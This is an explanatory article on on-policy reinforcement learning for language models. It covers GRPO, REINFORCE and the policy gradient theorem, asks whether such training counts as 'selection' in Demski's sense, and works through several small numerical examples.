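# On-policy reinforcement learning: training on data that the learner generates, and whether it is selection among fixed candidates

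## What is on-policy reinforcement learning, and what would make training selection?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical score, and changes to score higher. In supervised learning, by contrast, people assemble a dataset of inputs with the outputs they want, and train the system to reproduce those outputs. A reinforcement learning method is on-policy when it trains the system on behaviour that the current version of the system produces, so every change to the system also changes the data for the next round. Developers of large language models now use such methods as a regular stage of training, especially for mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is right.

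Many writers describe training as selection from a space of possible models, in which training scores the models and produces one that scored well. This description seems natural when the dataset is fixed, because the data used for scoring stay the same throughout. On-policy training has no fixed dataset, and whether the description still fits depends largely on what counts as a candidate.

### The vocabulary, on one maths problem

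Suppose a language model is asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20. It writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the neural network computes a probability for every possible next token, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities. The same model can therefore respond to the same problem in many ways. It may make ten pairs that each sum to 21 (1 + 20, 2 + 19 and so on) and reach 210, add the numbers one by one and make a mistake, or give a number without showing any working.

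The rule behind these draws is the policy, which Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt x and the action is a whole response y. The probability that a model with parameters θ responds to x with y is written π_θ(y | x). It equals the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each given x and the tokens before it in y. The parameters are the numbers in the network that training adjusts, and there are often several billion of them.

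A rollout is one complete sample from the policy, which here means one full answer. In games or robotics, a rollout is a long chain of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Lambert points out, however, that in the standard set-up for language models the prompts come from a list, and a response does not affect which prompt comes next.

The reward is a number that measures how good a rollout was. For maths problems it can be as simple as 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). A lucky guess of 210 then gets the same reward as a clean derivation.

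Expected reward is the average reward over everything the policy might do, weighted by how likely the policy is to do it:

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · r(x, y),

with a further average over the problems in the training set. When the reward is 1 or 0, expected reward is just the probability of a correct answer. If the model gets the sum right in a quarter of its attempts, J is 0.25. The advantage of a rollout is its reward minus this average, so a correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one an advantage of −0.25.

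One more quantity measures how far training has moved a model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between two distributions P and Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. Suppose the base model, from which reinforcement learning starts, gives correct responses a quarter of the time, and training turns it into a model that gives only correct responses, in the same proportions to each other as before. Each correct response becomes four times as likely, so the divergence of the new model from the base model is log 4, about 1.39. The divergence of the base model from the new model is infinite, because the base model gives wrong responses to which the new model assigns probability zero.

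Many training methods subtract a KL penalty from the expected reward. They maximize J(θ) − β · D(π_θ ‖ π_base), where β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the base model to increase reward.

### Two training loops

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, applies supervised learning to a model that can already produce text. The dataset pairs prompts with example answers that people or other AI systems wrote beforehand, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. Here is one pass through SFT next to one pass through on-policy reinforcement learning, both on maths problems.

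| Step | SFT on a fixed dataset | On-policy reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Take a problem | Draw a problem from the dataset | Draw a problem from a list |
| 2. Get a response | Look up the solution stored with it | Sample one or more responses from the current model |
| 3. Score it | No scoring: every stored solution counts as good | Compare each final answer with the reference answer |
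| 4. Update | Change the parameters so that the stored solution becomes more probable | Change the parameters so that responses with above-average reward become more probable and the others less |
| 5. Go on | Take the next stored pair | Sample again, from the changed model |

Before an SFT run starts, an engineer could print every example in the order training will use it. The thousandth example is the same whatever the model has learned from the first 999. Before the reinforcement learning run, the engineer could print the problems, the reference answers and the checker's code, but not the responses, because the model writes those during training and they depend on what it has learned so far.

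Say the model samples eight responses to the sum and two of them reach 210, both by pairing. The update makes pairing more likely on this problem, and probably on similar ones, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The next eight responses contain more pairing, and the model is then trained on those. If the two successes had come from adding one by one, the second batch would have contained more of that instead.

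*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a seven-billion-parameter language model for mathematics, introduced a widely used method of this type called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each problem, the current model samples a group of responses, and each response receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two right answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's normalized reward, and the update raises the token's probability if the value is positive and lowers it if the value is negative. A clipping rule stops this push once the token's probability has moved more than a set margin in the wanted direction, which matters only when several updates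 reuse one batch. In *DeepSeekMath*, the groups had 64 responses, the problems came from a pool of about 144,000, a KL penalty with β = 0.04 discouraged the model from drifting far from a reference model, and each batch was used for a single update. The rewards came from a second network trained to judge solutions. Later work on maths often uses a simple rule instead, and some of it drops the KL penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does in training models to solve problems using tools.

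*DeepSeekMath* also contains a formula that covers both SFT and GRPO. For each response in a set, it takes the parameter change that would make that response more probable and multiplies it by a coefficient. The update is the sum of these changes. In SFT, the responses come from a fixed distribution and the coefficient is always 1. In GRPO, they come from the current model, and the coefficient follows the advantage, so it can be negative. The loop arises because the current model generates the data. Negative coefficients alone would not create it, since one could score a fixed set of responses and make the bad ones less probable.

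According to Lambert, "on-policy" in the reinforcement learning literature means that exactly the current version of the system generated the training data, but people who tune language models on human preferences also apply the term to data from the same model at an earlier stage of training. He adds that most methods derived as on-policy are slightly off-policy in practice, because they train on responses from a copy of the model that is a few updates old.

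### Demski's distinction

"Selection" also needs a careful definition. Abram Demski made the clearest attempt to define it for optimization processes in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a post on a forum for AI alignment research. He starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to measure the power of an optimization process by how small a target it hits within a space of possibilities. Demski objects that "space of possibilities" can mean two quite different things.

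His model case of selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that constructs a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, tries another, and eventually outputs one. In his example, a candidate is a combination of weights for a neural network. The case has four defining features. The process can try any candidate in the space, and it gets direct feedback on each one it tries. A candidate's quality does not depend on the process's earlier choices. Only the final output matters, so bad candidates along the way do no harm.

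He contrasts this with steering, which he calls "control". His example is a heat-seeking missile, which moves its fins in response to sensor readings and flies only one path, without trying others to see which ends nearest the target. Each adjustment affects both the outcome and the options that remain. The other paths are only hypothetical, which makes a steering process hard to grade. One can compare the output of simulated annealing with a random candidate from the search space, but to grade the missile, someone first has to decide what it would have done otherwise.

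Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly uses a small random batch of data to compute a slight change in the parameters that would reduce the error, then makes that change. Demski puts this procedure "solidly" on the side of selection, although it seems to resemble the missile, since training follows a single path through the space of parameters and usually makes no jumps. He grants that its feedback is imperfect, but does not think selection requires perfect feedback. As for the single path, he treats local search, which considers only small modifications of the current candidate, as a search with a controller inside it that chooses where to look next with little computation. All the other candidates remain available, but the algorithm checks only a short list.

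It is reasonable to read SFT as selection among fixed candidates. An engineer could load any set of parameters and compute its error on the dataset, and the result would not depend on what the training run had done before. Training follows a narrow path through the candidates only because evaluating billions of them would take too much compute.

In the same post, Demski gives reinforcement learning as an example of control, the opposite of selection, in which earlier choices can completely change how good later choices would be. He seems to have in mind an agent's choices in its surroundings, where, for example, a robot that has driven into a corner has worse options than one that has not. In the maths problem, one answer does not affect how good the next would be. But each update to the parameters changes the responses that the model will produce next, and those responses determine the following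 update. Demski's example does not settle whether this different kind of dependence also disqualifies training as selection.

Demski extends the point to the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines with unknown odds. The odds never change, so no choice affects the value of a later one, yet Demski still counts the problem as control because the gambler keeps every win and every loss. Training a language model to answer single problems has the formal structure of a bandit. But the wrong answers that the model produces early in training only use computing time, and the developer discards them and keeps the final model. Demski notes that reinforcement learning grew out of an interest in agents that act well while they learn, but that people now mostly use it to produce a good agent. He calls this use "offline", meaning that only the end result matters, whereas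 in machine learning the word usually refers to training on a fixed dataset.

Selection can produce a controller. Lambert illustrates reinforcement learning with a thermostat that learns by trial and error to switch the heater on below 70°F. Once it has learned the rule, it is an ordinary thermostat, which Demski considers a clear case of control. The trial and error could still be selection, since Demski remarks that people very often find good controllers by search. Likewise, classifying a trained language model as a controller would not settle whether its training was selection.

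Demski acknowledges that he offers no formal definition. He tries several and finds a counterexample to each. Perfect feedback is not enough to make something selection, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is plainly not selection. Nor can the test be whether only the end result matters, because evolution has no end result and he is sure that natural selection is selection. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* was less sure, objecting that evolution only modifies organisms that already exist, and that an organism's fitness depends heavily on what evolution produced earlier, because other organisms make up much of its environment. The objection matters for on-policy training, where earlier updates also shape the conditions for later ones. If natural selection still counts as selection despite this, then selection cannot strictly require quality to be independent of earlier choices.

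Another comment under the post classes reinforcement learning as a control process without qualification. This conflicts with Demski's verdict on stochastic gradient descent, because GRPO and its relatives are both reinforcement learning and stochastic gradient descent. They use a batch of rollouts to estimate the policy gradient, the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest, and take a small step along it. Near the end of his post, Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis, and that one can apply both to the same process. For example, one can analyse a chess program as steering a game towards a win or as selecting among the moves it considers. So it makes more sense to go through the four features one at a time, saying what the candidates are each time, than to ask for a single label.

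### Three spaces of candidates

The candidates may be parameter settings. Each candidate is then a complete list of the numbers in the network, as in Demski's own example, and its natural score is the expected reward J(θ). On-policy training estimates the effect of each update from data that earlier updates helped produce. Does each parameter setting still have a single score, regardless of which settings training passed through earlier?

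The candidates may instead be output distributions, each of which assigns probabilities to responses for every prompt. This space is coarser, because different parameter settings can give exactly the same probabilities. For example, swapping two units in a layer of the network, together with their connections, reorders the parameters but leaves the output distribution unchanged. One can then ask whether the base model, the reward and the KL penalty (if there is one) together determine in advance the distribution that training moves towards, or whether the final distribution depends on the path training takes.

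The candidates may also be single behaviours, such as a particular way of working out a sum. Reinforcement learning has long been described as selection at this level. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, used the idea to contrast it with supervised learning, where the error shows the learner in which direction to change. A learner that gets only a score has to try alternatives, compare the results, and use "some kind of selection mechanism" to favour the better ones. If responses have a maximum length, as they did in *DeepSeekMath* (1,024 tokens), the set of possible responses is finite and does not change during training. But almost all of these responses are gibberish, and the model will never sample more than a tiny fraction of them. The question is whether training only shifts probability among responses that the base model already gives occasionally, or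 whether it also produces responses that the base model would practically never have given.

If the candidates are single behaviours, it is also unclear whether to measure their quality by reward or by advantage, the number GRPO uses to weight each response's update. A correct derivation of 210 always has a reward of 1, but its advantage is about +1.73 when two of the eight responses in its group are right and only +0.58 when six are.

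## Is the policy-gradient objective a fixed function of the parameters?

Unlike the advantage of a single behaviour, the expected reward J(θ) of a parameter setting θ does not change during training if certain things outside the policy stay the same.

### One number for each setting

The formula for J in the previous section covered single responses. In a longer rollout τ, the policy and its environment alternate. The policy picks action a_t in situation s_t with probability π_θ(a_t | s_t), and the environment then moves to the next situation with probability P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). In a University of Washington lecture on reinforcement learning, Jamieson writes the probability of the whole rollout as a product:

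P_θ(τ) = μ(s_0) · Π_t π_θ(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t),

where μ gives the probability of each starting situation. If R(τ) is the total reward of the rollout, the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) · R(τ).

The starting situations μ, the environment P and the reward rule R all come from outside the policy. If they stay fixed, θ is the only thing on the right-hand side that can vary. For the maths problems, this means that the list of problems, how often each comes up and the answer checker must stay the same. A run's history then affects J only through the θ it reaches. If one run reaches a given θ after a hundred updates and another reaches exactly the same θ after ten thousand, both models give the same responses with the same probabilities, and the checker marks them in the same way, so J is the same for both.

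*Policy Search*, a set of lecture slides (Parr, 2024), describes measuring this worth by sampling a starting situation, running the policy, recording the reward, and repeating until the average settles. Finding a good policy is then a generic optimization problem in which a black box returns f(x) for any x. The slides cover hill climbing, which tries a set of changes and keeps a good one, and genetic algorithms, which do the same with a whole population. Both are plainly selection in Demski's sense, and both can use the same J as a policy-gradient method. So one of Demski's four features, that a candidate's quality does not depend on earlier choices, holds for parameter settings as long as μ, P and R are fixed.

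### How the gradient accounts for changing data

The function J stays fixed even though every update changes the training data, because J(θ) is an average over the data that θ would produce. When θ changes, the data change, and the slope of J measures the effect on the average reward. For a single response y to a problem x, the derivation takes four lines, where ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to every parameter.

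1. J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · r(x, y). This is the definition.
2. ∇J(θ) = Σ_y r(x, y) · ∇π_θ(y | x). The reward rule does not contain θ, so only the probabilities have a slope.
3. ∇J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y | x) · r(x, y) · [∇π_θ(y | x) / π_θ(y | x)]. Multiplying and dividing by the probability changes nothing, but it turns the sum into an average over responses from the current model.
4. ∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x)], where E is the average over responses y from π_θ. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself.

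The factor ∇ log π is called the score. To estimate the last line, one samples responses, multiplies each reward by the score of its response, and takes the mean. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) traces this method to work from the 1960s. In reinforcement learning it is usually called REINFORCE, the name Ronald Williams gave it.

The shift in the data enters at line 2, where the slope falls on the probabilities of the responses. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) gives a more general formula, for the average of a quantity f that may itself depend on θ:

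∇E[f(y, θ)] = E[f(y, θ) · ∇ log p(y; θ) + ∇f(y, θ)].

In REINFORCE with a fixed reward rule, ∇f is zero, so only the score term remains. In supervised learning, including SFT, the examples come from a distribution that θ does not affect, so the score term vanishes and the whole gradient comes from the change in the loss on each example.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, explain the division by π in line 3 as a correction for oversampling, since responses that the policy prefers come up more often in the sample. The corrected estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over all batches the current policy might collect equals the true gradient, although the estimate from any one batch can differ from it (*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, 2026). Two runs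 that start from the same θ can therefore drift apart because they sample different responses, even though the objective is the same function of θ in both.

Subtracting the average reward from each reward also leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero and the average score is zero, as *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) shows. Multiplying the score by a number that is the same for every response therefore adds nothing on average. This is why the advantage can replace the reward, and why a rise in the average reward during training does not by itself change the objective.

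For longer rollouts, the logarithm turns the product P_θ(τ) into a sum. *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) points out that the terms for the starting situation and the environment do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero. This leaves the sum of ∇ log π over the actions, so the learner can estimate the gradient without a model of its environment.

Sutton and colleagues proved a version of this result known as the policy gradient theorem:

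∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) · Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) · Q(s, a).

Here d(s) measures how often the current policy visits situation s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a there and following the current policy afterwards. The formula needs no term for the change in d, because Q accounts for the situations that follow an action. A robot that turns left more often at a junction will also see more of the left-hand corridor, but Q for turning left already includes the expected reward from that corridor. The proof shows this by splitting the change in a situation's value into the effect of choosing differently there and the change in the value of the next situation, then splitting the latter in the same way until the end of the rollout.

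Sutton and colleagues also proved that a method of this type converges, in the sense that the gradient tends to zero. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, the policy is smooth enough, the steps shrink at a suitable rate and the estimate of Q has a particular form. They describe the end point as a locally optimal policy. A fixed J can have many such points, and which one a run approaches depends on where it started and on the random samples it drew.

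### Two actions, one parameter

A very small example shows what the fixed function does not provide. A policy has one parameter θ and two actions. The good action has reward 1 and the bad one reward 0. The policy picks the good action with probability

p = σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)),

which climbs from almost 0 when θ is very negative to almost 1 when θ is very positive. Expected reward is p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0, so J(θ) = p. Its slope is p(1 − p).

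| | θ = 0 | θ = −7 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward J = p | 0.5 | 0.0009 |
| Slope p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0009 |
| Estimate from one rollout, good action | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| Estimate from one rollout, bad action | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that the estimate is zero | 50% | 99.9% |
| Rollouts needed before the typical error is as small as the slope | 1 | about 1,100 |

At θ = −7, a one-rollout estimate of the gradient is zero about 999 times in 1,000 and about a thousand times too large otherwise. Its average equals the true gradient, as the derivation shows, but a learner that takes a few hundred rollouts will most likely get only zeros. Subtracting the average reward barely helps, since it only turns the zeros into 0.0000008. Sampling larger groups helps only slowly: with 64 rollouts at a time, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, about 94 groups in 100 still contain no success.

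J is just as well defined at −7 as at 0. Someone who wanted to compare the two settings could load each in turn, collect fresh rollouts from it and average the rewards. An on-policy learner does not do this. It collects rollouts only from the setting it currently has, and what they reveal about the function depends on where that is. (Reweighting can make old rollouts informative about other settings, within limits that belong to the discussion of off-policy methods.)

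A supervised loss does not have this problem. If the dataset contains the good action as an example to imitate, the loss is −log σ(θ), and this one example is enough to compute it at any θ. The loss is 0.69 at θ = 0 and 7.00 at θ = −7. Its slope has size 1 − p, or 0.5 at θ = 0 and 0.999 at θ = −7, so the update towards the good action is largest where the policy is worst. The comparison is a little unfair, because whoever made the dataset already knew which action was good, while the reinforcement learner has to find out.

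*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, on a task where both kinds of training are possible. It trains the same type of network in two ways to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. One version used the ordinary supervised loss, which is minus the log probability of the right label. The other sampled a label, received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise, and was trained with REINFORCE. The supervised version improved steadily, but the REINFORCE version made no meaningful progress from its low starting accuracy, even with a very large number of samples per image.

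The supervised loss also has a different shape, so sampling noise is only part of the explanation. In the two-action example, even with exact slopes, getting from θ = −7 to θ = 0 would take about 139 times as many small steps by climbing p as by climbing log p. The two functions rise and fall together and have their maximum in the same place, but p is nearly flat where the policy is bad.

### Which function do practical methods climb?

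Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked this out for the common methods with rewards of 1 or 0. They use the same general form of update as *DeepSeekMath*: the current model samples M answers to a question x, and a weight multiplies ∇ log π for each. Let p_θ(x) be the probability that the model answers x correctly. Their result is that the average update is the gradient of

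J_h(θ) = E_x[h(p_θ(x))],

where h is a function of one number and depends on the rule for the weights.

The argument applies whenever an answer's weight depends only on whether that answer is correct and on how many of the other M − 1 are. For a given number of other correct answers, the answer's average contribution is ∇p_θ(x) times the difference between the weight for a correct answer and the weight for a wrong one. The distribution of that number depends only on p and M, so averaging over it leaves ∇p times a factor that, for fixed M, depends only on p. That factor is the slope of some function h of p. If correct answers always get a larger weight than wrong ones, h increases with p.

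The table gives the transformation for each method that Davis and Recht consider. The last column shows how many small steps the two-action example takes to go from θ = −7 to θ = 0, relative to the number for log p, assuming exact slopes.

| Method | Weights | Transformation h(p) | Relative number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones | p | 139 |
| Rejection sampling from M answers | Equal weights on the correct answers; skip the question if there are none | Close to log p, and closer as M grows | 1 in the limit |
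| Rejection sampling until B answers are correct | Equal weights on the B correct answers | Exactly log p | 1 |
| GRPO | Reward minus group mean, divided by the standard deviation | Close to 2 arcsin √p | 8.3 |
| GRPO with the variance in place of the standard deviation | Reward minus group mean, divided by the variance | Close to log(p / (1 − p)) | 0.9 |

GRPO's average update is the gradient of one fixed function of θ, even though its advantages change as the model improves.

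The arcsine form is an idealization for large groups. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht find that a larger constant brings h closer to plain p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) reaches the same arcsine function for GRPO with no KL penalty and one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect. The training run in *DeepSeekMath* made one update per batch but used a KL penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the function independently and adds that when all responses in a group get the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and implementations typically skip the problem.

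Thrampoulidis and colleagues also analyse RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE that subtracts from each reward the mean reward of the other responses in the group. RLOO gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of p itself. So GRPO changes the objective by dividing by the standard deviation, not by subtracting a mean.

Davis and Recht doubt that the choice of h matters much. With a single question, every increasing h ranks parameter settings in the same order. With many questions and a model flexible enough to get all of them right, every such h also has the same optimum, which is to put all the probability on correct answers. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classification. They see no reason to prefer any h to p itself, though they grant that h may affect the course of training.

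When there are several questions and the model cannot solve them all, methods can rank parameter settings differently, even though each method gives every setting a fixed score. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and an easier one 50% of the time under one setting, and 2% and 48% of the time under another. The average success rate is 25.5% under the first setting and 25% under the second, so REINFORCE's objective ranks the first higher. Under log p, the second ranks higher because it gains 0.69 on the hard problem and loses 0.04 on the easier one. It also ranks higher under GRPO's function, with a gain of 0.083 and a loss of 0.040.

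The experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* suggest that such differences matter in practice. Its method, MaxRL, divides the sum of the scores of the correct answers by the number of correct answers, and so maximizes a function close to log p. The authors trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 maths problems, with 16 responses per problem and 1,000 updates. MaxRL did as well as GRPO or better on all four test sets, though the authors were testing their own method. The result does not conflict with what Davis and Recht proved, since none of these models came near the optimum at which all the objectives agree. The paper also points out that GRPO's function, oddly, gives extra weight to problems the model almost always solves, as well as to those it almost never solves. A problem with a 99% success rate gets the same weight as one with a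 1% rate, and five times as much as one with a 50% rate.

The number of samples plays a different role in these methods. In REINFORCE, more rollouts per question give a less noisy estimate of the slope of the same function p. In MaxRL, they change the function. With N rollouts, the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of

Σ_{k=1}^{N} (1/k) · pass@k,

where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. With N = 1 this is just p, and as N grows its gradient approaches that of log p. Davis and Recht's analysis of rejection sampling from M answers leads to the same function. Small details of the code count as well. The practical version of MaxRL also subtracts an average score, but skips questions without a correct answer, and this alone turns the function for N rollouts into the one for N − 1. *RL2ML* (2026) builds further methods around this exact match between the number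 of rollouts and the function climbed.

A better-shaped function does not help a learner that never samples a success. In the two-action example at θ = −7, log p has a slope of 0.999, but the function for eight rollouts has a slope of only 0.007. That is eight times the slope of p but still tiny, because eight rollouts almost never include the good action. Davis and Recht say that no method in this family makes progress if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

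For practical methods, then, the number of rollouts per question, the rule for the weights and the small constant in the denominator must also stay fixed, along with μ, P and R. A developer who changes one of them halfway through a run also changes the function that training is maximizing. Some popular algorithms may not be maximizing any function at all. Wu, Shi and colleagues, in *Understanding Policy Gradient Algorithms*, cite a finding by Nota and Thomas that the usual implementations do not estimate the gradient of any function.

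## When does reinforcement learning have no fixed objective?

On a fixed task, every parameter setting θ has a single expected reward J(θ), but training may still not climb a fixed function, for either of two unrelated reasons. The average update may not be the gradient of any function, even if the task never changes. Or the reward may depend on the learner, as when the learner plays against copies of itself or its own answers determine what counts as correct.

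### An update that is not a gradient

In games and robotics it is hard to estimate how an action affects rewards hundreds of steps later, so most algorithms give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The discounted objective is J_γ(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t · R_t], and its gradient is

∇J_γ(θ) = E[Σ_t γ^t · ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · Q_γ(s_t, a_t)],

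where Q_γ is the expected discounted reward from step t onwards. The discount enters twice, once inside Q_γ and once as the outer factor γ^t, which gives less weight to situations that come late in a rollout. With γ = 0.99, the outer factor at step 500 is only 0.0066, so the learner would hardly learn from decisions made that late. Most implementations leave it out.

Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the average update without this factor need not be the gradient of any function. The proof uses the symmetry of a smooth function's second derivatives. The slope in θ₁ changes with θ₂ at the same rate as the slope in θ₂ changes with θ₁, so an update rule that lacks this symmetry cannot be a gradient.

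Their counterexample has two decisions. The agent first continues with probability p₁ = σ(θ₁) or stops. If it continues, it takes a good action with probability p₂ = σ(θ₂) and receives a reward of 1. Without the outer factor, the average update is

- γ · p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂ for θ₁,
- p₁ · p₂(1 − p₂) for θ₂.

The θ₁ update changes with θ₂ at the rate γ · p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂). The θ₂ update changes with θ₁ at the rate p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂), so the two rates are equal only if γ = 1.

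If the updates were the gradient of some function, adding them up along any path between two points would give the same total. But when γ = 0.9 and both probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the total is 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.54 if p₁ rises first and 0.20 + 0.324 = 0.524 if p₂ rises first. The updates are therefore not the gradient of any function. The learner still improves in this example, because each component of the update has the same sign as that component of the true gradient.

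The asymmetry comes from the situations the policy visits. Nota and Thomas rewrite the update as Σ_s d(s) · ∇V_γ(s), where V_γ(s) is the expected discounted reward from situation s onwards and the weight d(s) depends partly on how often the current policy reaches s. The update treats these weights as constant, although they change with θ. When γ = 1, the weights reduce to the probabilities of the starting situations, which θ does not affect.

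In another of their examples, the learner ends up with the worst possible policy. It has one parameter, which sets the probability p of choosing action A over action B in every situation, and γ = 0, so each action is judged only by its immediate reward. In the first situation, A earns +1 and B earns −1. The second situation follows whichever action is chosen. There, A earns −2 and then +100, while B earns +2 and then −100. Always choosing A gives both the higher first reward and the higher total, which is 99 against −99 for always choosing B. The first situation contributes 2p(1 − p) to the average update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p), so the average update always makes B more likely. If the update had kept the outer factor, the second situation would have had zero weight.

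With only one parameter, however, any continuous update rule is the slope of some function, and here that function is −2p. This learner therefore climbs a fixed function, but the function ranks policies in exactly the wrong order. An update rule can thus be a gradient and still lead to a bad policy. Conversely, temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating the value of situations, converges to a reasonable estimate under suitable conditions even though its average update is generally not a gradient.

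The number of real algorithms with this problem is less certain than it once seemed. Nota and Thomas (2020) examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, found that all eight drop the outer factor, and concluded that most such algorithms do not follow the gradient of any function. In October 2026 they revised the paper and narrowed the claim. The theorem covers only the average update under the current policy, with exact values of Q_γ, but several of the eight algorithms add other terms or reuse old data. They also stopped calling the worst policy a "fixed point", because θ falls without limit in the example.

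Reinforcement learning on language models usually avoids the problem. With γ = 1, the update is the true gradient of the undiscounted reward, and GRPO gives early and late tokens of a response the same weight. Treating the whole response as a single action leaves no later steps to discount.

### Models that change their own data

Outside reinforcement learning, too, people train models as if the data were fixed when in fact they depend on θ. Suppose a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when someone acts on the predictions of model θ, and ℓ(z; θ) for that model's loss on an example z. They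 then define two kinds of good model:

- A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with each θ scored on the data that it induces itself.
- A model θ* is performatively stable if it minimizes E_{z∼D(θ*)}[ℓ(z; θ)] over all θ, with every θ scored on the data that θ* induces.

One half of their coin-flip example, with numbers filled in, shows the difference. A forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5 + θ, and the event happens with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, so a higher forecast makes the event more likely. The loss is the squared error.

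| | θ | Forecast | How often the event happens | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast is perfectly accurate. The optimal forecast is exaggerated, but this makes the event more certain, which reduces the loss by more than the exaggeration adds.

Repeated refitting can converge to the stable point. A forecaster who starts at θ = 0 sees the event happen 70% of the time and refits to θ = 0.2, then to 0.24, then to 0.248, and settles at 0.25. One who started at the optimum would see a frequency of 76.7% and refit to 0.267, moving away from the optimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges quickly to a stable point if the loss function is curved strongly enough and a small change in θ changes the data only a little. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal points also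 lie close together. Neither result holds in general. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that a stable model can have a much higher loss than the optimal one, and develops methods for finding the optimum directly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this work, notes that there can also be several stable points.

Policy gradient methods search for the optimal point, though they may find only a local optimum. REINFORCE accounts for how θ changes the data, which refitting ignores. The bank would struggle to do this because it usually doesn't know how its forecasts change what borrowers do. A language model can compute the probability of each of its own responses, so the learner can use the score ∇ log π to estimate how changing θ affects its data.

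The two points can be far apart when a language model trains on its own output. Suppose it learns to imitate its own responses, with no filter for correctness, by minimizing −log π_θ(y | x). Every θ is then stable, because no model imitates these responses better than the one that generated them. But an optimal model always gives the same response to a given problem, since only such a model can predict its own output with certainty.

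In performative prediction, the rule that links models to data stays fixed. Perdomo and colleagues require that deploying the same model at different times gives the same data distribution. Each model θ therefore has one score, as it does in reinforcement learning on a fixed task, even if refitting does not find the best-scoring one.

### Rewards that depend on the learner

In the model case of selection that Demski describes in *Selection vs Control*, a candidate's quality does not depend on earlier choices, so a run that reached the same θ at two different times would have the same score both times. When the reward depends on the learner, whether the scores match varies from case to case.

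Developers who have no reference answers sometimes use majority votes. The model samples several answers to each problem, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward. Suppose the model samples three answers to the sum, and each is either 210, which is correct, or the same wrong answer. If the model gives 210 in 60% of its attempts, a sampled 210 has an 84% chance of a reward. If it gives 210 in only 30%, the chance is 51%. The reward for a single behaviour, such as answering 210, therefore depends on the policy, unlike the reward from a checker that has the reference answer.

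Parameter settings still have a fixed score. If p is the probability of 210, the expected majority-vote reward is 1 − p(1 − p), whatever the model did earlier in training. Its slope with respect to the logit log(p / (1 − p)) is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

which is exactly the average REINFORCE update that Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, derives for three samples. In this two-answer case, training climbs a fixed function that measures how often the model agrees with itself. The function is highest when the model always gives the same answer, right or wrong. A model that starts above 50% on 210 moves towards 210, and one that starts below moves towards the wrong answer. If an older copy of the model casts the votes, the score of θ also depends on which copy the developer kept, and it is no longer fixed.

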